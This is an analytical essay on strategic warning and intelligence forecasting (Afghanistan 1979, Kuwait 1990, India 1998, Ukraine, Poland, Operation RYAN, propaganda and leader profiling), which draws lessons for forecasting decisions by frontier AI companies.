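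The Americans watched Soviet involvement grow during the year. On 14 September Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, told the White House that small Soviet combat units might already have arrived. Six days later he urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to have a presidential committee discuss how the United States should react to a Soviet move, according to the CIA's *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan*. But most analysts expected Moscow to keep adding advisers and small units, not to take over the war.

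Spying in September could not have uncovered the decision to invade, because the Soviet leaders had not yet made it. A few senior men around Leonid Brezhnev decided to invade in early December, against the advice of their top generals, and the Politburo (the renamed Presidium) approved the decision on 12 December. The CIA sent out an alert on 19 December that Moscow had crossed a significant threshold. Reports of a huge airlift began to arrive on Christmas Eve. Flights into Afghanistan had begun to surge by the next morning and reached some 250 to 300 over the following days (MacEachin 2007, *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*).

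The analysts tracked the Soviet troops well but misjudged the leaders. They were right about the harm an invasion would do to the Soviet Union, as the next ten years showed, and in March that reasoning had led them to predict correctly that Moscow would hold back. By December the same reasons for restraint still applied, but they no longer decided the matter, because Brezhnev's circle distrusted the new Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and feared losing Afghanistan altogether.

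### Kuwait, 1990

From mid-July 1990, American satellites showed Iraqi divisions gathering on the border with Kuwait, and by the end of the month about 100,000 troops were there. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, was in a dispute with Kuwait over oil and debt, so he might have been preparing to invade or only trying to frighten the Kuwaitis into paying. Analysts could not tell which from satellite pictures alone, because the same army could serve either purpose.

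Charles Allen was the national intelligence officer for warning, whose job was to alert the government to threats that other analysts might miss. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war", which put the chance of some Iraqi military operation above 60%. That day Saddam told the American ambassador that nothing would happen before talks with Kuwait. The leaders of Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia also assured Washington that Saddam would not invade. Patrick Lang of the Defense Intelligence Agency argued on 30 July that Iraq's force was far larger than a bluff required. On 1 August Allen warned that an attack was imminent, and Iraq invaded early the next morning.

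It is still unclear when Saddam decided. His Republican Guard was planning the invasion in July, but he may have kept the choice open until the talks collapsed on 1 August. If so, 60% was a sensible forecast, and a report on 25 July that he had definitely decided would have been wrong, even though he went on to invade.

Senior officials gave more weight to people who knew Saddam personally, and they may also have discounted Allen's warnings because warning was his job. Discounting such warnings can be reasonable, provided one also checks how often past warnings were correct.

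### India, 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and the US government learned of the first tests from India's announcement. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which came to power in March at the head of a coalition, had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". By most accounts, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee gave his scientists the go-ahead in early April, about five weeks before the first tests.

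There were few visible signs of India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. In 1995 American satellites had photographed work at the same desert site, and the US ambassador had shown Indian officials a picture to persuade them to stop. The Indians learned from this what the satellites could detect, so in 1998 they did much of the work at night and put vehicles back in their usual places by morning. Very few people knew of the plan, and Indian officials gave visiting Americans reassuring answers.

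The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure. Jeremiah reported in June 1998 that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the BJP would act as they would have in its place. They expected the threat of sanctions to deter the new government from keeping its promise to test. Jeremiah also found too few human sources and too few people to study the satellite pictures, and recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge the prevailing view.

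The manifesto did not promise a test, let alone give a date, and parties often drop manifesto promises in office. Still, it was public and the party was now in power, which was reason at least to watch the test site more closely.

### Competing explanations

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in a 1962 history of Pearl Harbor that American officials had received signs of the Japanese attack but could not pick them out from the irrelevant and misleading material around them, which she called noise. Noise does not explain the September forecast on Cuba, because the reports that mattered had not come in. According to Lehman, the CIA's files did hold 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. But this noise did not stop analysts from using reports from agents and refugees to identify San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site by about 1 October 1962.

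In hindsight, an unrelated event can also look like an early sign of a decision. Looking back for early clues, Lehman found only one, an intercepted personal message of 11 April to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at a missile test range. The Presidium notes now show that Khrushchev proposed putting missiles in Cuba almost six weeks after that message, so the message may have had nothing to do with his proposal.

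Noise better explains the failure in Israel, although Egypt deliberately created much of it. It explains little about Kuwait, where the Iraqi troops were in plain view, or about India, where analysts had few signals to work with.

Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, because evidence about intentions is ambiguous, each reform creates new problems, and policymakers often make the most damaging mistakes. Kent had already written that no conceivable system could be sure of predicting what a foreign government would do in such a situation. He also opposed always warning of the worst case as a remedy, because readers would either ignore the warnings or panic.

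Israel's experience after 1973 is good evidence for Betts's argument. An official commission recommended more competition between agencies and more room for dissent. Military intelligence kept a "devil's advocate" unit to challenge the prevailing view, and the unit's head reportedly issued four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked in October 2023. Officers had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack but dismissed it as unrealistic.

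Even if some failures are inevitable, a particular one may have been avoidable. Smith argues that Kent's staff could have listed their assumptions and told readers which ones the conclusion depended on. This might not have changed the forecast, but the White House would have seen how easily it could be wrong.

Erik Dahl, in a 2013 book on surprise attacks, argues that governments prevent them when they have specific warning and leaders who are willing to listen, and that general warnings are too easy to set aside. John F. Kennedy received both kinds of warning about Cuba within two months. He responded to McCone's suspicions in August by ordering studies and closer monitoring, but photographs of particular launch sites in October led him to order a naval blockade within about ten days. Two other cases are consistent with Dahl's view that specific warning fails when leaders are unwilling to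 listen. In Israel, even the specific warning on the last night produced only a partial call-up, and in Washington, officials did not accept Allen's figure of 60%.

Specific warning is also rare. A CIA training guide, *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), draws on a study of more than two dozen surprises, and its advice assumes that clear and timely reporting will remain rare. Copple therefore wants military planners to stop relying on unmistakable warning and to act on an opponent's readiness to attack. That would have helped Israel in October 1973, but it also risks disruptive false alarms. Israel had gone on alert that spring without a war following, and mobilising its reserves took much of the workforce out of the economy.

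A fourth explanation is that the agencies gave warning and leaders did not accept it. Copple cites Borer, Twining and Burkett, who make this case for the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, the Korean War and Afghanistan. It is the best explanation for Kuwait. It is only partly true of Afghanistan, because the agencies warned of a growing Soviet role but most of their analysts did not forecast an invasion on the scale of the one that followed. It does not explain India, because analysts had given no warning for leaders to reject.

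This explanation also serves the agencies' interests. After the Cuban crisis, a presidential advisory board asked McCone for a review of the agencies' performance. The review was broadly favourable, and according to Smith, one board member called its praise for the CIA a "snow job". The board's own report rated the agencies' work before 14 October poorly. A company's account of what its staff noticed before an incident may be self-serving in the same way.

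Dahl's explanation covers more of the record than the others, but it does little to explain why the forecasts were wrong. In all five cases, many analysts or officials thought the step would do the leader more harm than good, and so thought it unlikely. The CIA guide warns against assuming that the other side reasons as we do, and against underestimating its commitment and its willingness to take risks. Those warnings fit India and Israel well. But in Cuba and Afghanistan, the analysts were largely right about the harm, and the leaders went ahead anyway. A forecaster who is sure that releasing a certain model would be a mistake has some evidence that the lab won't release it, but should allow for the possibility that the executives will release it anyway.

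### Degrees of success

Ikani argues that calling a case a success or a failure hides the stage at which a warning broke down. Ikani's typology rates warnings on three dimensions: analytical (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the people who could act) and political (whether those people took it seriously and had time and options left). The rating on each dimension can be full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, or complete failure.

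A warning can be a full success even if nobody stops the event. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 as a success because the US government received, understood and accepted them. Improving a warning on one dimension can also weaken it on another. Analysts who simplify a finding to get a minister's attention may make it less accurate, and sending a warning quickly leaves less time to check it.

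Ikani applied the scale to other events, including Britain's warnings about COVID-19 and the European Union's before Russia annexed Crimea. A rough rating of the five cases here might look like this:

| Case | Time from decision to event | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, to 19 September 1962 | About 20 weeks, to the first photographs | Significant failure | Moderate | Moderate |
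| Israel, 1973 | About a year | Significant failure | Moderate | Significant failure |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | 12 days, to the airlift | Moderate | Near success | Moderate |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Unclear, perhaps only a day | Near success for Allen, moderate for others | Near success | Significant failure |
| India, 1998 | About 5 weeks | Complete failure | No warning to pass on | No warning to receive |

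These failures call for different remedies, since more satellites would have helped little in the Kuwait case and more attentive officials would have helped little in the India case. The times in the second column also matter, because a secret that lasts a year gives outsiders many chances to discover it, while a decision carried out within days may leave them only the preparations as evidence.

The typology covers only threats that materialised, so it leaves out false alarms, which also have to be counted to judge a forecaster fairly. An agency that warned of war every month would score well whenever a war came, and its wrong warnings in the other months would not count against it.

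### How companies differ from states

Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, travelled to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert to present Khrushchev's plan to Castro, according to Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*. Soviet officers who talked about such a mission risked prison or execution. AI companies can use code names and keep groups small, but their employees can resign, join a rival or call a reporter. The risk of losing their jobs or being sued deters many of them from talking, but evidently not all, since OpenAI's plan to restrict GPT-5.6 leaked a day before the company announced it.

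No hostile government guards a lab's secrets either. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, and lawsuits have already made internal OpenAI emails public. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, also risks legal action if it misleads investors. An executive who made a false statement about a pause would be taking a legal risk that Sadat did not face when he announced a false release of reservists. Saying nothing, however, is often lawful. Forecasters should therefore expect silence and selective disclosure from companies more often than elaborate deception.

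A lab also has to reveal most releases eventually, because it earns money from a model mainly by selling access to it. Khrushchev similarly intended to declare the missiles in Cuba once they were in place. The comparison works less well for internal deployment and pauses, which a company may never need to announce.

Other differences make companies harder to forecast. The CIA had spy planes, intercepted messages and agents on the ground, while most people who watch AI labs have only published documents, job advertisements and whatever insiders tell them. Lab executives also leave less to see, because they can give staff access to a finished model by changing a few permissions, whereas Khrushchev needed ships and Saddam needed tanks on the roads. A lab can also reverse a decision faster than an army can. OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, so a warning that took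 three weeks to reach officials would have arrived after the pause ended.

Forecasters of AI companies get more practice than Kent's analysts, who faced an unprecedented decision that Moscow never repeated. The leading labs release new models every few months, so outsiders can regularly check their forecasts and correct their methods. They have had far fewer chances to do this with safety pauses, where their position is still closer to that of Kent's analysts.

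## Which warning indicators worked

Cynthia Grabo spent some 25 years on the US government staff that watched for signs of a Soviet attack. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified handbook on this work, and an abridged version appeared in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. Her method starts from the work a decision creates for other people, so analysts can use it without knowing what the leader is thinking.

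### Listing the preparations

The analyst first assumes that the leader has already decided, then works out everything subordinates would have to do. An army about to invade has to move fuel and ammunition forward, call up reservists, prepare hospitals and cancel leave. Grabo drew such items from logic, history, the adversary's military doctrine and its behavior in recent crises.

These items make up the indicator list. Grabo used "indicator" for a step the adversary might take and "indication" for evidence that the adversary may have taken that step. The list goes to the people who run satellites, listening posts and agents, so that they know what to look for. It also shows the analyst which steps nobody can observe. This matters because a lack of reports about fuel depots, for example, is informative only if someone has been watching them.

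The analyst should then give more weight to a few preparations that are unusual, expensive and hard to reverse than to many routine ones. In the summer of 1968, before it invaded Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union called up reservists and took trucks away from the harvest, under cover of a supply exercise. Acts like these are costly signals, which are actions that would be expensive for someone who was bluffing. A government that only wanted to frighten its neighbour could parade its tanks, and would have little reason to disrupt its own harvest.

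The method has much less to offer when a decision needs hardly any preparation, such as a pause at an AI company.

### A modern variant

In 2022 the CIA's journal published a proposal for a "Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique", which treats "dynamic" capabilities as the best evidence of intent. An armoured brigade in its barracks is a static capability, and it becomes dynamic when it drives towards a border. When in doubt, analysts using the technique should give more weight to what a leader is doing than to what the leader is saying.

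The analyst first replaces the question "Will this government fall?" with "What is the most likely path to its fall, and how far along that path is the country now?" The analyst then builds a general account of how governments fall, using past cases and outside experts, and adapts it to the country. Next, the analyst uses the evidence to judge how far along the path the country is, and bases the probability on that position. The proposal illustrates this with a gas leak. An explosion is unlikely (1–20%) if there is at most a faint trace of gas in the house, possible (20–50%) if there is a definite leak in the basement, likely (50–80%) if the basement is full of gas, and 80–99% probable if there is gas throughout the house. If new information shows that the path was wrong, the analyst revises it.

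Iran in 1978 shows how this could work for events other than invasions. CIA analysts expected the shah to survive because he had crushed protests before and seemed willing to do so again. An analyst who had sketched a path to revolution would have included a step at which the shah holds back from using force. His hesitation from late 1977 onwards would then have counted as movement along that path, but the analysts treated it as a temporary departure from his usual behaviour. According to the proposal, even counting it as movement along the path might have justified only about a 20% probability that he would never use decisive force.

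The example was chosen with hindsight. The probability bands depend on how far an actor has come, but a forecaster also needs to know how many of the actors who came that far turned back. Analysts using the technique check whether a country has a history of feigning attacks, which helps, but they have no way to turn that history into a number.

### Ukraine, 2021–2022

In the spring of 2021, Russia massed roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced that they were going home. It began a second build-up that autumn. After the first build-up, troops near the border were weak evidence on their own of a coming invasion, and Russia made the second look like training exercises, as Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) note in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*.

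The United States and Britain also had Russia's plans. The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, recounts how their intelligence services uncovered Putin's intention to invade and why most of Europe dismissed it. At the end of October 2021 the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent Kyiv memos with their new assessments, according to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*. In January William Burns, the CIA's director, told Zelenskyy that the Russians meant to seize an airport just outside the capital, and Russian paratroopers landed there on the first day of the war.

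Meanwhile, the preparations were becoming more expensive. Russia brought units to Belarus from its far east, thousands of kilometres away, and sent landing ships from its Baltic and northern fleets to the Black Sea. In late January, Reuters reported, citing US officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. Donated red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, and few people get hurt in an exercise, so little blood is needed for one. Ukraine's deputy defence minister publicly dismissed the report.

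Until mid-February, US officials said they did not know whether Putin had made a final decision. They warned of an invasion anyway because the plans and the preparations matched. On 24 February Russia attacked from the north, south and east, "just as the U.S. and the U.K. warned it would" (Stars and Stripes, *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion*, 2022).

Stars and Stripes reports that Washington shared vast amounts of information with France, Germany and EU leaders. An unnamed German official told the Financial Times that Berlin agreed Russia had everything in place for an invasion, but interpreted this differently. Hvylya's *Don't Listen, It's Nonsense* reports that French and German intelligence rejected until the end the idea of a full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv. A British defence intelligence official said the French had started from the question "Why would he?"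 and the British from "Why wouldn't he?"

The French view was reasonable in some ways. Invading would be ruinously expensive for Russia, and it was. Washington had also been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and the allies may not have seen the most sensitive sources. But the French, like the American analysts of Cuba in 1962, put too much weight on how much the step would harm the country taking it. They also had to explain why Russia was paying for preparations that a bluff did not need.

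The British and Americans were less successful at forecasting the war itself. Many of their officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that Ukraine's resilience surprised most outsiders. Officials could not judge how well the Ukrainians would fight from a list of Russian preparations.

### Poland, 1980–1981

In the summer of 1980, strikes in Poland led to Solidarity, an independent trade union movement that soon threatened the communist government's hold on power. US officials mainly worried that the Soviet army would crush it. President Carter publicly warned of a Soviet intervention in December 1980, and the Reagan administration issued similar warnings the next spring. The Soviets did not invade. Instead, on the night of 12 December 1981, Poland's own leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, used Polish soldiers and police to impose martial law.

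Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski, a senior officer on the Polish General Staff and a long-time aide to Jaruzelski, had been passing secrets to the CIA since the early 1970s (Kramer, 2009, *The Kuklinski Files and the Polish Crisis of 1980-1981*). He sent it detailed plans for martial law. US officials told the Vatican about the plans, and in early November 1981 a KGB source there reported that the CIA had them. The investigation that followed put Kuklinski in danger, and the CIA smuggled him out of Poland.

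MacEachin (2000), in *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980–1981*, reconstructs what Kuklinski knew when he reached the United States on 11 November. In late September the General Staff had set up workstations with special communications equipment from which to run the country under martial law. On 31 October a senior officer told Kuklinski that the decision to impose martial law had been made and that Jaruzelski was settling the timing with his allies. MacEachin thinks it reasonable to presume that Kuklinski told the CIA on arrival what he later told the public, which would have given Washington a month's notice.

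Other signs were public. In October the government extended conscripts' service by two months and sent small teams of soldiers into about 2,000 villages, officially to help with local problems. At the end of November it proposed a law against strikes. On 2 December about 1,000 police, some arriving by helicopter, stormed a firefighters' academy that striking cadets had occupied.

In the first week of December, the CIA told a few senior officials that Poland's preparations for martial law were essentially complete and that it could come with little warning. The report did not address whether Jaruzelski had decided to impose it. On 1 December, Secretary of State Alexander Haig was still urging Reagan to send economic aid that would strengthen Solidarity.

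On the evening of 12 December, officials in Washington learned that Poland's telephone and telex links with the West were down, its borders were closed and the police were arresting people. CIA staff still argued over whether this was martial law or another local crackdown, and some did not want to raise a false alarm. Those who had studied Kuklinski's reports recognised the plan. One of them knew that it called for an announcement at 6 a.m. Warsaw time, went to check, and returned with the news that Jaruzelski had just spoken on the radio.

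In a summary of the study, MacEachin (2001) concludes that the Americans had collected enough information but misinterpreted it. Neither analysts nor policymakers believed that Polish leaders would, or could, use their army against their own people unless Soviet troops intervened. History News Network's *New Book Publishes Key Documents on 25th Anniversary of Crackdown on Solidarity* adds that US officials had concluded earlier in 1981 that Poland's leaders would use martial law only to deter Moscow.

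In Grabo's terms, Washington was using an indicator list for the wrong decision. It watched Soviet divisions closely and correctly judged that they were not about to move, since Moscow had not prepared even a small supporting force when martial law began. But the lack of Soviet preparations was little evidence of what Jaruzelski would do with his own troops, which he could get ready in far less time.

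The State Department later said it had known martial law was possible but not whether or when it would come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland Claims CIA Mole Warned U.S. of Plans to Impose Martial Law*. This explanation is reasonable for the plans themselves, because Polish officers had been drafting them since 1980 and governments draw up many plans they never use. It is less convincing for the autumn of 1981, when the preparations sped up and an insider reported a decision.

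Nelson argues in *US Strategic Early Warning in Poland (1980-1981)*, a memoir of work in US Army intelligence in Europe, that there was no failure, because the army had warned of martial law more than a year ahead. If so, the warning came long before Jaruzelski decided, and officials who had heard it still did not recognize when martial law was imminent. Critics have also accused the CIA of guarding Kuklinski's reports so tightly that they were useless. MacEachin gives more weight to the mistaken assumption, but secrecy probably made it harder to correct, since few people saw the evidence against it.

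According to *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025), Richard Betts distinguished "factual-technical" warnings, where the hard part is collecting the information, from "contingent-political" ones, where the hard part is analysing it. Poland fits the second kind well, because better satellites would not have helped predict what Jaruzelski would do. France and Germany had the same trouble with Putin, since they agreed with the Americans about the troops but not about his intentions.

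### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide programme, called RYAN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations.

Much of what outsiders know about Operation RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain and later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow told its London officers to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night, track the movements of senior officials, and watch for an increase in the slaughter of cattle. It also told them to monitor blood donation and the price paid to donors, although Britain did not pay blood donors. By late 1984 a KGB catalogue listed 292 indicators.

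In design, this was close to Grabo's method. The Soviets had imagined what an attack would require, listed the steps and sent people to look for them. But many of the signs they chose often change for ordinary reasons. If each of the 292 signs had a one-in-twenty chance of looking abnormal in a quiet month, about 15 would look abnormal in a typical quiet month, enough for an anxious reader in Moscow to find a pattern.

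The way officers reported the signs made this worse. According to Gordievsky, the officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. A long list of signs is much less informative than it looks when everyone filling it in knows which answer headquarters expects.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and Moscow sent urgent messages to its stations abroad. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the danger had been real, but the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent. Either way, the programme had given Soviet leaders evidence for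 an attack that nobody was preparing.

The Soviet bloc had better evidence than any count of lit windows. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO's headquarters, could read the alliance's documents and has said that he reported no sign of a planned attack.

Blood supplies were on the watch list both in London and near Ukraine. In London they were a poor indicator, because donor drives happen every year and the blood goes to ordinary hospitals. Near Ukraine the blood was reportedly with troops in the field, where it would soon spoil, so the likelihood ratio was much higher. An analyst who reuses an indicator in a new case has to re-estimate how often it would appear if nothing were going to happen.

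### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Even a good indicator helps only if the people making the judgement pay attention to it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study which signs people rely on when they judge an adversary's intentions. It examined how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration viewed the Soviet Union, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

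Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. If they judge by military capabilities, their assessments should change when the adversary's forces grow or shrink. If they judge by other actions that involve sacrifice or risk, their assessments should change when the adversary does something such as signing a binding arms treaty or invading a weaker country. Her own explanation, "selective attention", predicts that leaders and intelligence services will look at different things. Leaders favour information that is vivid, above all their impressions from meeting the other side, and that fits their existing beliefs and theories. Intelligence services favour what they are best at measuring, usually weapons and troops.

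For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked whether assessments changed when a given kind of sign changed, and then whether officials cited that sign as their reason. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Reagan, for instance, came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev largely through their meetings, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained suspicious despite Gorbachev's costly concessions. Debenedetti's *Q&A* (2016), an interview with Yarhi-Milo, states more bluntly that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

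The study is a limited guide to forecasting. Yarhi-Milo did not test whether anyone's judgement was correct, so a leader's impression could be more accurate than a count of missiles. She also studied beliefs about long-term aims, which may form differently from a forecast that a leader will act next month. But her finding fits the way senior officials in Washington treated Allen's warnings about Kuwait.

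Among people who follow AI companies, those who have had dinner with a chief executive may put too much faith in how sincere the executive seemed, and those who track data centres may treat computing power as a sign of intent because they can count it.

### Ranking the signs

The ranking below is a judgement based on these cases, for a forecaster who wants to learn of a decision early enough to prepare.

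| Type of sign | How specific to one decision | How costly to fake | Usual notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans or orders from an inside source or an intercept | High for an order, much lower for a contingency plan | Moderate, since someone can mislead a source | Weeks to months | Kuklinski's reports, Russia's invasion plans |
| 2. Expensive preparations with few other uses | High | High | Days to weeks | Blood supplies near Ukraine |
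| 3. A large general build-up | Medium, because it also suits a bluff | High, but a bluffer may pay | Weeks to months | Russian troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 |
| 4. The first steps in carrying out the decision | Very high | High | Hours | Closed borders and dead telephone lines in Poland |
| 5. Impressions from meeting the leader | Low | Low | Unpredictable | Reagan's view of Gorbachev |
| 6. Changes in everyday activity | Very low | Low | Unpredictable | Lit windows in London |

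Inside information comes first because it can reveal the decision long before anything visible happens. It is also the easiest indicator to misjudge without other evidence, since a plan may never be carried out and a source may be wrong. The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine was strong because Russia was visibly doing what its plans required, at a cost that rose each month.

The first steps in carrying out a decision are the most specific signs, but they rank only fourth because they come so late. They are more useful to someone who has to shut a border or protect a computer network within hours than to someone planning for next month. A general build-up comes earlier but is less specific. It should prompt forecasters to list the more specific preparations that would have to follow, and to raise their estimate if those appear.

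## What leaders' words and written commitments predict

An inside source gives the best warning of a secret decision, but few forecasters have one, whereas all of them can study what leaders say in public. The chief executives of frontier labs often write essays, give interviews and testify, and their companies publish policies on when they will stop. A leader may lie, change course or not have decided yet, so researchers have looked for ways to infer intentions from words without taking them at face value. Some analyse changes in what a government broadcasts. Others build psychological profiles of leaders or, more recently, get AI models to imitate them. Outsiders can test some of AI companies' written promises more directly, by comparing them with what the companies later did.

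### Nazi propaganda and the captured records

During the Second World War, a branch of the US Federal Communications Commission monitored enemy radio. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* recounts that the branch issued its first analytic report on 6 December 1941. In it, the analysts noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and was not appealing for peace, as it had in earlier periods of tension. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had spotted a real change, but it did not indicate where or when Japan would attack.

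From January 1943 they also wrote a weekly report on Nazi propaganda, based on Germany's foreign broadcasts and summaries of its domestic ones. Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later checked their work against German records. George (1955), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, examined how to infer an opponent's initiatives from his propaganda, and he followed it with a book in 1959.

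According to *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of that book, George reconstructed the reasoning behind the analysts' inferences and compared the inferences with the historical record. His 20 case studies covered questions such as whether Germany would launch an offensive in Russia in 1943 and what its leaders expected of an Allied second front in 1942.

Most of the inferences that George could score were accurate, but this isn't a success rate for predicting decisions, because some of the inferences were about what German leaders believed or about conditions inside Germany. George could also score only the inferences that the records confirmed or contradicted.

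When the content of the broadcasts changed, the analysts asked what the propagandists were trying to achieve with that audience, and then what the leaders must expect or intend for that aim to make sense. They also had to consider other reasons for the change. Often the clue was whether a theme appeared at all, not how often. Small differences between what the Nazis told different audiences could be revealing too.

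British analysts used this reasoning on Germany's V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets it later fired at London. They assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead Germans about an increase in German power, so they took his promises of retaliation to mean that some new weapon existed. They also assumed that he would not raise hopes too far ahead of the date when he could satisfy them. They allowed him about three months at most and estimated that German leaders expected to use the weapon in early 1944. The analysts had inferred the intention well, but Allied bombing set the programme back, and the first flying bombs did not hit London until that June.

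The FCC's analysts did less well on the V-weapons. They also did poorly on North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942, because nobody had told them about the landings or asked them to look for German worries about the region. They kept looking instead for signs of concern about an attack across the English Channel. George also recognised that leaders planning a surprise may choose not to prepare their public for it, which leaves analysts nothing to detect.

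The same problem affects AI companies, whose public statements tend to change before a general release but do not have to change before an internal deployment. Labs also control their messaging less tightly than Goebbels's ministry did, so when an executive drops a familiar phrase in an interview, the reason may be a new policy or just tiredness. Comparing what a company tells investors, regulators and its own staff in the same week is probably more useful.

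### Scoring a leader's personality and beliefs

US analysts profile foreign leaders from afar, often with little first-hand material, according to The Cipher Brief's *Profiling from Afar*. Two academic methods turn a leader's public words into numbers.

The political scientist Margaret Hermann measures seven traits of leaders from their words, including distrust of others, need for power, belief in one's ability to control events, and conceptual complexity. She prefers spontaneous interview answers to speeches, which aides often write, and recommends at least 50 answers of 100 words or more. Each score is a percentage. For conceptual complexity, an analyst counts words that allow for nuance, such as "possibly", and words that don't, such as "absolutely". A leader who uses 60 nuanced words and 40 absolute ones scores 60%, which the analyst compares with the average for other leaders.

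In one check, Hermann used profiles of 21 leaders to rate how each should behave, then compared her ratings with those of journalists and former officials who had observed the leaders. The average correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method therefore seems to capture how leaders come across to people who have dealt with them, but that is far from forecasting a particular decision. A trait that stays the same all year cannot explain why a chief executive paused training in August rather than in March.

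The other method, operational code analysis, measures beliefs. Nathan Leites developed the idea at RAND around 1950 in studies of Soviet leaders, and in 1969 George reorganised it into ten questions, such as whether the leader sees politics as essentially harmonious or full of conflict. Stephen Walker and colleagues later automated much of the scoring by classifying the verbs a leader uses. Rewarding, promising and supporting count as cooperative, while punishing, threatening and opposing count as conflictual. One index covers the actions that leaders attribute to themselves:

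(cooperative verbs − conflictual verbs) ÷ all such verbs

The index runs from −1 to +1. A leader who uses 70 cooperative and 30 conflictual verbs scores +0.4. A second index scores the actions the leader attributes to others in the same way.

Unlike most personality traits, these scores can change quickly. Walker and colleagues found that President Carter's statements expressed a more hostile view of the political world after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. To forecast a leader's actions, though, an analyst would need score changes that came before the leader acted, and a count of the times when the score changed and nothing happened.

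### Clinical profiles

*The Past, Present and Future of Leadership Analysis* (Dekleva, 2023) traces a third approach to 1943, when the head of American wartime intelligence asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a profile of Adolf Hitler. Langer's team interviewed people who had known Hitler, read his speeches and writings, and watched films of him. Langer thought the most plausible outcome was that Hitler would kill himself as the war ended, and Hitler did so in April 1945.

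Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist, joined the CIA in 1965 and founded a unit that built profiles in much the same way, from a leader's childhood, career, relationships, speeches and writings. Its best-known work helped President Carter prepare for the Camp David talks between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. The profiles were meant to help him understand how the two men negotiated, which is different from predicting what they would decide alone.

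Dekleva, a psychiatrist who published profiles with Post, acknowledges that nobody has evaluated this work using rigorous outcome measures. Its influence is also hard to measure, because officials edit the profiles, take parts out of context or distrust them. Langer's forecast about Hitler is striking, but to judge the method we would also need to know about the forecasts that were wrong.

Even a famous profile can be hard to judge right or wrong. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Post argued that Saddam Hussein was a calculating survivor who could reverse course if he believed his power was at stake. Saddam kept his forces in Kuwait until an American-led army drove them out. Post might have misjudged him, or Saddam might never have believed the threat. A conditional forecast like this requires separately estimating what the leader believes, which is often the hardest part.

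Stephen Dyson, a political scientist, and Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, examined how Washington had judged Saddam Hussein over several decades. They argued in 2011 that the American and Iraqi governments had chronically misread each other. For example, Saddam thought American intelligence agencies were good enough to know that he no longer had banned weapons, so he didn't understand how threatening his evasions looked. Few foreign leaders had received more American attention. The case doesn't give an error rate for leadership analysis, but it is a reason not to assume that years of studying a leader will make the analysis reliable.

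Recent profiles, including Dekleva's, put less emphasis on mental illness and describe how leaders gained power, whom they trust and how they make critical decisions. These descriptions are probably the most useful part for people who follow AI companies, since they may identify the two or three colleagues whose objections could stop a release. They also don't require diagnosing a leader from a distance, which American psychiatrists' ethical rules forbid.

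### AI models that imitate leaders

In January 2025 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built a chatbot that let its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The CIA did not publish how often the virtual leaders responded as the real ones did.

There are few public tests against real decisions. In one from 2025, the economists Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair simulated the July 2025 meeting of the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, using AI versions of its members. They found that political pressure made the simulated members more divided. The committee resembles an AI company's leadership in some ways, since a small group decides in private after talking a lot in public. But the test covered only one meeting, and almost everyone expected the committee to leave rates unchanged, as it did. Reproducing that result would tell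 us little about whether a simulation could predict a surprise.

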